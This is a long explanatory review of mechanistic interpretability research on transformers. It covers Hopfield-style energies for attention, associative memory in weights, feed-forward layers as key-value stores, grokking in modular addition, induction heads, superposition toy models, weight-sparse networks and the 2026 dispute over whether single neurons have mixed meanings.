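The separate matrices for keys and values are a bigger obstacle to the energy argument. Suppose the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each key's value is the other key. With β = 10, the first update turns the query (0.8, 0.2) into about (0.002, 0.998). The second gives almost exactly (1, 0), the third almost exactly (0, 1), and the state keeps alternating between the two. No quantity can fall at every step of a cycle, so this memory has no energy in Hopfield's sense. It still retrieves well, since each cue reliably produces its own value.

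Xu and colleagues found that an attention head's output is one downhill step on a log-sum-exp energy only if its key matrix equals its value matrix and its query matrix equals its output matrix. A standard transformer learns all four matrices separately.

Researchers do not agree on how much this matters. *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) presents standard softmax attention as gradient descent on a free energy, a quantity borrowed from physics. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues write in *NRGPT* (2025) that nobody knows how to fit the usual GPT design into a well-defined energy-based framework. Part of the disagreement is about scope, since an energy is easier to find for a single attention step than for a whole network. Each layer has its own weights, so a step that lowers one layer's energy may raise the next one's. Nobody has yet found one quantity that falls at every layer of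 a standard transformer.

### Redesigning the transformer to have an energy

One response is to build a transformer that meets the conditions. *Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses attention layers designed to minimise a chosen energy. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), the network applies a single block repeatedly instead of stacking different ones, and the attention has no separate value matrix. Its update also contains an extra term, because a token's state enters the energy both as a query and as a key for other tokens, and the energy's slope has a part for each role. The network was competitive at completing images and at two tasks on graphs, and for images it used far fewer parameters than a standard transformer. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) illustrates the process with a picture of a dog in which half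 of the pieces are missing.

Hopfield's network does something much closer to completing an image than to predicting text. Dehmamy and colleagues explain that the visible pieces of an image should hardly change while the missing ones are filled in, whereas a GPT has to turn every token into the one that follows it. They therefore gave each token its own energy, which depends on the tokens before it, and again used one set of weights for all layers. A token's energy is guaranteed to fall only after the earlier tokens have settled, and only if the step sizes are restricted. The settings that guarantee this descent did not necessarily give the best models, which suggests that enforcing it can make a model worse.

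Xu and colleagues kept more of the usual design. They tied the attention matrices as their derivation requires, and tied the two feed-forward matrices so that each neuron adds a multiple of the vector it responds to into the residual stream. Language models with a few hundred million parameters trained stably under these constraints and could match ordinary Llama-style models. Separate keys and values may therefore matter less at that size than the swapped example suggests. But each layer still has its own energy, and the researchers replaced the usual way of encoding word order because it complicated the derivation.

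The attention formula follows from a Hopfield network with two groups of units, provided that one group, the memory units, responds instantly. The other group, the feature units, holds the network's state, and the memory units hold how closely that state matches each stored pattern. Masumura and Taki (2025) extended the theory by dropping the assumption of instant response in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*. In a transformer, the memory units then become a hidden state that keeps a running average of attention scores across successive layers, and softmax acts on this average.

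The change adds no parameters. It lowered the perplexity of a small GPT-2 from 22.87 to 20.70. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) For a Llama-type model on the same collection of Wikipedia articles, it fell much less, from 14.49 to 14.29. Vectors at different positions tend to become alike in deep transformers, but with this change they stayed more distinct. These results show that Hopfield networks can lead to useful designs, but the results are weaker evidence about how standard transformers work. Masumura and Taki do not require symmetric weights either, so they have no guarantee that an energy falls. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) goes further in the same direction, giving the token states momentum and letting the attention shares adjust gradually.

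*Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (Kawata and Suzuki, 2026) examines how a network learns to retrieve the right information, which the work above does not explain. It uses an idealised task in which the context mixes many documents, and each token's vector has one part that identifies its document and another for its content. Given a query that identifies one document, the network must find that document's tokens and predict a number from them, such as how positive the document is. Kawata and Suzuki treat each document as a probability distribution over tokens, so that its length no longer matters.

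They proved that a shallow transformer can learn this task from n examples, and showed how fast its error falls as n grows. The error shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of 1/n, but a lower bound with the same exponent shows that no other method could do substantially better. The proof applies to the network that fits the examples best, and doesn't show whether gradient descent would find it. It also assumes that the vectors identifying any two documents have a dot product of zero or less, which rules out most of the confusion between similar cues that limited Hopfield's network.

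### Associations stored in a matrix

A model that knows the capital of France without reading it in the prompt must have stored the answer in its weights. The simplest way to store such pairs is an old one, the linear associative memory of the early 1970s. For each pair, take a key vector k and a value vector v, and set

W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Here vkᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of v times the b-th entry of k. If the values equal the keys and all entries are +1 or −1, this is Hopfield's weight formula, apart from the factor 1/N and the zeros on the diagonal. Multiplying W by a key of length one gives

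Wkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ·kⱼ)vᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other pairs. It is the cross-talk of this memory. If the keys are at right angles to each other, it vanishes and recall is perfect. With the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6, asking for the first value returns v₁ + 0.6v₂.

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but a linear memory can hold many more than d pairs if it only has to pick the right answer from a list. Suppose d is 1,000 and the memory holds 10,000 pairs of random unit vectors. Two random keys typically have a dot product of about 0.03. The cross-talk adds up to a vector about three times as long as the correct value, so the output as a whole is far from that value. But the cross-talk points in no particular direction. If we score each of the 10,000 possible answers by its dot product with the output, the correct one scores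 about 1, give or take 0.1, and the best wrong one only about 0.4. A language model picks tokens the same way, by comparing a final vector with one vector for each token.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes an associative memory matrix from the work of Alberto Bietti and colleagues. The keys are word vectors, and the value for each word is the sum of the output vectors of all possible next words, each multiplied by the logarithm of its probability. Multiplying the matrix by a word's vector then retrieves how likely each word is to come next. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti and colleagues found that small transformers quickly learn which words tend to follow which, but are slower to develop induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

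Gradient descent produces sums of this form even if nobody designed the layer as a memory. For a layer that multiplies its input x by W, each training example changes W by an error signal times xᵀ. After training, W therefore equals its starting value plus one such product for every example. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to express any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a memory whose keys are the inputs it received during training. The identity is exact, but for a language model the sum would have a term for every token of the training text, which makes it too long to explain anything unless someone finds a way to summarise it.

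### What the feed-forward layers hold

In a standard transformer the feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of the parameters, so they are an obvious place to look for stored knowledge. Leaving out the bias terms, the formula for such a layer is

MLP(h) = Σ σ(kᵢ·h)vᵢ

with one term for each neuron. The key kᵢ is the neuron's row in the first matrix and the value vᵢ is its column in the second. The layer compares the stream with every key and adds up the values in proportion to the neurons' activations. Unlike in attention, no softmax makes these proportions sum to one.

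In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested whether people can interpret the keys and values. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they retrieved the 25 passages from the training text that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 passages and found at least one for every key. One key responded to passages that ended in "press", and another to passages about television shows. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns concerned wording, often just the last word, while in the higher layers more of them concerned the topic.

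The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final vector, to find the token with the highest score. They then checked whether this token followed the passage that activated the key most strongly. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10, but in the higher layers it did up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. The values in those higher layers clearly carry information about the next word, although the great majority fail this strict test.

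A single memory also rarely determines a layer's prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its values. The exceptions were often very common words or very short inputs. So even with a perfect description of each key and value, researchers would still have to explain how hundreds of them combine.

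The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, looking only at the passages with the strongest responses. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, reports a 2025 hypothesis that would explain why keys respond to several patterns. The ReLU function selects keys less precisely than an exponential would, which may encourage networks to store several unrelated facts under the same key. Even so, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that the network's own units are almost as easy to interpret as the features researchers obtain by training a second network.

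Jia and colleagues also describe a competing hypothesis that attention matters more than feed-forward layers for storing knowledge. The value matrices of attention heads can hold associations in the same way as feed-forward weights. Eshaan Nichani, Jason Lee and Alberto Bietti proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) that a one-layer transformer can store a set of artificial facts in its value matrices, in its feed-forward layer, or split between them.

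### How much a trained network can store

In the same work, Nichani and colleagues proved that the number of associations such memories can hold grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. This agrees with the example above, where a thousand-by-thousand matrix, which has a million weights, could hold far more than a thousand pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (2023), Vivien Cabannes, Elvis Dohmatob and Bietti derived how the error of an outer-product memory falls as the matrix and the amount of training data grow.

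Experiments on trained models also find that storage capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), they estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if it sees each fact often enough. John Morris and colleagues used random strings, which a model can predict only by memorising them. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), they estimate about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. The two figures are compatible because the first measures facts that a model can reproduce, while the second measures everything it retains about a string.

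By comparison, picking one of 10,000 answers takes about 13 bits, so the matrix in the example stores roughly 0.13 bits per weight. The matrix could hold more, but the difference still suggests that gradient descent stores associations more efficiently than adding them up does.

The number of facts a model memorises depends on repetition as well as model size. Jia and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2024) measured this number as a model passed through the same data repeatedly. With each pass, the number rises by a constant fraction of the remaining gap to a ceiling, which itself increases linearly with model size. Lu and colleagues concluded that memorising every fact in a public database such as Wikidata is almost impossible under normal training conditions.

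This agreement between theory and measurement is weak evidence that trained networks use the specific kind of memory the theory describes. A parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information, so any storage scheme that uses a constant fraction of the available bits will show the same growth in proportion to the number of parameters.

### Looking up facts and using them

The memory view is most convincing when a cue leads directly to an answer. It explains how a network can complete a familiar phrase from its first words, and why adding one association can disturb others. It also predicts that, whatever its capacity, a model will confuse facts more often when their keys are similar.

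The associative-memory view explains much less about how models answer questions that need several steps. To name the capital of the country where a certain writer was born, a model has to find the country first and then use it as the cue for a second lookup. The formulas describe each lookup, but they don't explain how the first result reaches a later layer in a form that matches the second set of keys. Even recalling one fact can involve several components. Jia and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers blocked different parts of a model as it completed factual statements. Early feed-forward layers added information about the subject, and attention in later layers extracted the attribute needed to complete the statement.

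The theory also leaves open what happens when two memories conflict. A prompt may state that a company has moved its headquarters, while the weights still hold the old city. Attention can retrieve the new city from the text while a feed-forward layer retrieves the old one from the weights, with both working correctly. The output then depends on how strongly each contributes to the logits. Jia and colleagues report that changing how attention heads distribute their attention can shift a model towards either fact. Predicting which one a model will favour on a new prompt would require knowing what controls those heads.

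## Experiments on small trained networks

The theory of associative memory describes what a network could store and retrieve. To find out what gradient descent actually produces, researchers often choose a task with known answers and train a network small enough to analyse in full. They can then try every input, retrain the network with one thing changed, and check their explanation against the weights.

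If a small network uses some mechanism, then the mechanism is possible and gradient descent can produce it. A large model has more components, learns from different data and may solve the problem in another way, so researchers still have to check whether it uses the same mechanism.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to keep only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

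The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data before rising to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported this kind of late, sudden generalisation in 2022, and researchers call it grokking.

From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the two angles together make more than a full turn. The network's table of token vectors gives each number a the coordinates

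cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113

The whole number k is a frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. This network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, the attention heads and the feed-forward layer combine the coordinates of a and b into those of their sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

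These identities require products of two inputs. An attention head can supply them because it multiplies a value by a share that also depends on the input. Two of the four heads do this, while the other two make the coordinates larger. The output weights then compute, for every possible answer c,

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is lower otherwise, though sometimes only slightly. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The two scores add up to about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer, so using several frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

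This account might describe only part of what the network does, so Nanda and colleagues tested it by altering the network. If it is right, only ten directions in the neurons' activations should matter for the output, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing everything outside these directions halved the loss, while removing the ten directions raised it from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons, each with a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, raised the tiny loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, learned the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each.

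### What happens before the sudden improvement

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They computed the loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies from the logits, which should greatly increase the loss if the network relies on the circle but barely change it if the network has memorised its answers. They also computed the loss with only those frequencies left in.

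For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised, and removing the five frequencies did little harm. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing them did more and more harm, and the network did better and better with only them, although the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. The network was already building the general algorithm, but *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised solution was still spoiling the algorithm's answers. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised solution faded and the test loss suddenly dropped.

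The likely cause of grokking is weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights during training. The general algorithm works with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it once both fit the training data. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, these networks did not grok. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell together, without a delay.

So a sudden change in what a network can do may follow a long, gradual change inside it. But Nanda and colleagues had to know the network's final algorithm to measure the gradual change, and even with those measurements they could not predict when the sudden one would come. Researchers have since proposed more general theories of training phases.

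### Two algorithms for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use a different algorithm from the one described above. They call that one the clock and the new one the pizza.

The pizza algorithm places the numbers on the same kind of circle but then takes the average of the two points. Its coordinates are

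cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. The averages of all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network has to determine which line, or which slice of the pizza, contains the point. The factor in front can be negative, which moves the point to the opposite side of the centre, so the network needs something like an absolute value. Two ReLU neurons can provide this, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the network does not need to multiply its inputs.

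The pizza algorithm is easy to recognise because it does poorly when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. Their average then falls near the centre and hardly indicates the answer. The logit for the right answer should therefore depend on the distance between a and b, whereas with the clock it should not. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a transformer whose attention shares they had fixed, so that its heads could not multiply inputs. When they kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. One circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three together gave 91.4%, because the circles fail on different pairs. A standard transformer showed the clock's pattern instead.

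Even with the same training data, changes smaller than fixing the attention shares, such as a different random start or slightly different settings, could lead to a different algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width or the strength of attention, the networks switched abruptly between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others did not use a circle at all. If two tiny networks can differ this much on a task this simple, it is risky to assume that a large model adds the way a small one does. Researchers can disagree about what counts as a different algorithm, however. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these networks all use the same algorithm if it is described abstractly enough.

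Researchers can also miss an algorithm because they analyse the network in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one networks use for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the method looked messy because the analysis arranged the numbers by size. Every prime has a number whose powers give all the nonzero remainders. Modulo 7, 3 is such a number, with 3² equal to 2, 3³ equal to 6 and 3⁵ equal to 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can therefore add the exponents 2 and 3 and look up 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network again uses only a few frequencies, and it multiplies by adding exponents on a circle.

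### Induction heads

Researchers first analysed induction heads in small networks and then looked for them in large ones. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B.

This takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position that holds B also records that A came before it. The induction head is in a later layer. At the second A, its query matches positions that record a preceding A. The head attends to the one that holds B and copies B, making it more likely as the next token. In associative memory terms, the key is the previous token and the value is the current one. The procedure works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training.

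Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, a language model's ability to predict better by using earlier text. They measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, and tracked it in 34 models of many sizes. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability it would without the extra text. Induction heads formed in the same period. The exceptions were single-layer models, in which induction heads cannot form and in-context learning hardly improved.

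Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to test whether the heads produce the learning. They let every head mix the key of each token with the key of the token before it, which makes one layer enough for induction. One-layer models then developed in-context learning too, and deeper models developed it earlier than they had without the change. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

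Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was weaker. They had not removed heads from their largest models and had only 15 snapshots of those models' training. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that copied random sequences and also did more abstract things. One attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. But models might learn many useful ways to combine layers at the same point in training, and induction heads might be only one of them.

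Later work found other heads that matter for learning from examples. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with a new country, a language model can often give the capital. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads that carry a compact representation of such a task. To find them, researchers average each head's output over prompts for the task, then shuffle the answers in a prompt so its examples no longer make sense. Inserting the average output of certain heads, now called function-vector heads, makes the correct answer more likely again. Only some of these heads behave like induction heads on repeated random text.

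Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten solved examples of a task and measured its accuracy on a new case, first with all heads intact and then with some removed by replacing their output with its average. Removing function-vector heads did much more damage, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads also lowered accuracy, but some of them score highly as function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the strongest function-vector heads intact, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads.

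Olsson and colleagues had measured something else, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, so this does not simply refute them. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. The importance of induction heads also depends on the task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did far worse but stayed above chance.

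Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Induction appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vectors became noticeable around step 16,000. Some heads lost much of their induction behaviour as they became function-vector heads, and none changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. Induction may therefore be a step towards the later mechanism, although they did not test what happens if induction heads never form. Experiments on small models were right about the existence and function of induction heads, but they were a poor guide to how heavily larger models depend on these heads when learning a task from examples.

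### Five features in two dimensions

Small networks can also help explain why many neurons are polysemantic. One possible reason is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues call superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), they built a network in which they could watch it arise.

The network receives a list x of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to recover the original list:

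x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature in the smaller space. Multiplying by W compresses the list, and multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far the result points in each feature's direction. The vector b shifts the results. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. Each feature is zero with a probability called the sparsity and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

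Elhage and colleagues trained such a network with five features and two dimensions. When all features were always present, it represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

To see how this can work, take a regular pentagon with directions of length one. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31. All other pairs are 144° apart and have a dot product of −0.81. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the five results before the ReLU are

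1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so only two errors of 0.31 remain. A bias of −0.31 removes these too but lowers the correct value to 0.69. The network can compensate by making the directions longer. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, it recovers 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 almost exactly, although weaker values of the feature come out too low.

The arrangement fails when certain features occur together. Suppose the first and third features are present with a value of 1. In the version with length one and no bias, each has an output of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, but the second feature, which is absent, has the largest output, 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The benefit of superposition therefore depends on how often features occur together. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five are present in about 8% of inputs, and at 80% sparsity in about 26%.

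Without the ReLU, negative overlaps cause errors just as positive ones do, and the best network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions. The overlaps are the same cross-talk that limits associative memories.

Elhage and colleagues found that a network can switch abruptly from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition as the feature's sparsity or importance changes. They also trained networks to compute the absolute values of features in superposition, which showed that networks can compute with such features as well as store them. But they chose the features, made them independent and set their sparsity. They warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" and suspected that the tidy shapes were partly peculiar to the toy model. Evidence about superposition in real networks has to come from recordings of their neurons.

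The toy model has also become useful for testing other methods, because the right answer is known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents a way to split a network's weights into separate mechanisms. In the toy model, each feature should have one mechanism, consisting only of that feature's column of W. A method that cannot find these columns is unlikely to be reliable on a language model, where nobody can check the result this way.

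### Superposition and model size

As language models get bigger, their loss falls fairly regularly, roughly as a power of their size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a version of the toy model to test whether superposition could be the reason. They gave it up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and varied the number of dimensions. By adjusting weight decay, they could encourage or discourage superposition without changing the data.

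With little superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features, so its loss comes from the features it leaves out. How fast the loss falls as dimensions are added depends on how frequent those features are. For example, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2, doubling the number of dimensions should lower the loss by only about 13%.

With strong superposition, the network represents all the features and the loss comes from their overlaps. When many directions share m dimensions, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m, as it is for random keys in a linear memory. Doubling the dimensions therefore halves the loss across a wide range of feature frequencies.

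Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and that their losses fit this prediction. These measurements on large models are better evidence than the toy model alone, but they are still indirect. Other theories also predict that loss falls as a power of model size, and the toy model has no transformer layers, so it covers only the part of the loss that comes from fitting too many tokens and concepts into too few dimensions.

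### Training networks with few connections

If superposition makes networks hard to interpret, one approach is to train less entangled networks from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained language models with most of the weights forced to zero. Each neuron or attention head can then read from and write to only a few places, which leaves fewer connections to trace.

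The researchers compared sparse models with ordinary, dense ones on a set of simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well, and counted what was left. The remaining circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average than those in dense models with a similar loss on general text. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

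A small circuit is easier to understand, but the same weight may belong to several circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore examines single weights across many contexts and concludes that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually. Such weights are rare in dense models.

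Setting most weights to zero makes a model of a given size less capable, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes these models as having only "some language modeling capability". The 16-fold figure does not reflect this reduction in capability, because it compares models with similar loss, regardless of size. It also comes from simple behaviours, and the advantage may not be as large for complicated ones.

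A sparse model is also a different network from the dense one people use, and the experiments on modular addition show that two networks can do the same task differently. The OpenAI researchers tried to connect the sparse and dense models by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between their activations at each layer. They trained the pair so that a computation can start in one model, cross a bridge and continue in the other while still predicting text well. If this works, the two models represent enough of the same information at each layer for one to take over from the other. They could still compute that information by different steps, so a circuit from the sparse model remains a hypothesis about the dense one until someone tests it there.

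## Recordings of single neurons and the dispute over mixed meanings

Elhage and colleagues chose the features of their toy network, but nobody has a list of the features in a real one. Researchers instead record which inputs activate a neuron and try to work out what those inputs have in common. The inputs often seem unrelated, which persuaded much of the field that the single neuron is the wrong unit to study. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that he and others had misread the evidence.

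### How to read a neuron

Researchers run the network on a large collection of texts or images and keep the inputs that activate the neuron most. A person or a language model then proposes a description, such as "mentions of boats". Geva and colleagues stopped roughly here, after their students looked for patterns in 25 passages per key. Testing a description requires inputs that were not used to write it. A judge can use the description to predict which new passages will activate the neuron, or how strongly it will respond to each token. Researchers can also write new text that fits the description and check whether the neuron responds.

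The strongest activations are a tiny and unusual sample. A neuron that is active on 1% of the tokens in a collection of 10 billion is active 100 million times, so the top 25 cases are one in four million. A description that fits all 25 may fit few of the others. Explanations of neurons also changed with the dataset in work from 2021 cited in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026).

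Even a consistent response can be ambiguous. A neuron that is very active at the word "for" in loops, in a model of computer code, may be responding to loops or just to the word. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) separates the two by taking the neuron's response in loops and subtracting its average response to "for" elsewhere, such as in a comment. It then divides the difference by the usual spread of the neuron's activity, because a difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron that varies by tenths and negligible for one that varies by tens. A second set of prompts, with different code around the same loops, shows how much of the result is noise.

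These readings all concern what activates a neuron, but its effect on the output may be simpler. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, that adds the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. Going by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix hacking with the Bible, but it adds the same word in both cases.

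### The cat-and-car neuron and the labels of 2023

The best-known neuron with mixed meanings is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues presented it in *Zoom In* (2020), which set out the circuits programme. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) quotes an early description: "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

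Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and superposition is one possible explanation. *Zoom In* supported this explanation with a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog-detecting neurons. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

Cammarata later started a project at OpenAI to interpret neurons automatically. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and wrote a description of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activations on text from the description alone, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. In 2023, about 5,200 of the model's 307,200 neurons (1.7%) passed by the project's most generous measure. A low score could mean that a neuron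 had no single meaning, but GPT-4 might also have written a poor description or made poor predictions from a good one.

Anthropic published a similarly discouraging result that year in *Towards Monosemanticity*. A rater scored neurons from a small one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Many researchers gave up on neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders.

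### A V shape and the growth of a neuron

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, looked again at the images for the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it responds to a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The lack of response to the dobermann is evidence against the neuron representing animals in general.

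The news aggregator HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. The revised version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that their common feature is the V shape. This is a more modest claim than calling the neuron a V detector, which should respond to a V on any object.

The essay's more general idea is recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains related meanings during training. Cammarata gives the example of a language-model neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these meanings would call the neuron polysemantic. Superposition predicts that a network will combine unrelated things because they rarely occur together, whereas recursive generalization predicts that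 each new meaning will be close to an older one. Researchers can test these predictions by following a neuron through training. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 and followed the least understandable neurons he could find, they expanded into neighbouring meanings.

He also rejects the old interpretation of the car circuit, because no later neuron recovers information about the car from the dog neurons. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of that kind.

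Some neurons seem to mix meanings only because the observer has missed what their inputs have in common. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that mostly fired on "pr", but also on strings of encoded characters in web addresses and on some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

An inventive reader can find a common theme in almost any list. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), a sympathetic essay, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that Italy produces them all. Such a theme explains the neuron only if it also predicts what else will activate it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University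 called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

The evidence from image networks is more systematic. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the architecture. After he changed it to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions were broader, such as one for many kinds of car, but they did not mix unrelated things.

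This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces a network to give them unrelated meanings, but it does not rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. A transformer's feed-forward layer usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors that the neurons add to the stream cannot all be perpendicular. The neurons' contributions would overlap in the stream even if each neuron had exactly one meaning.

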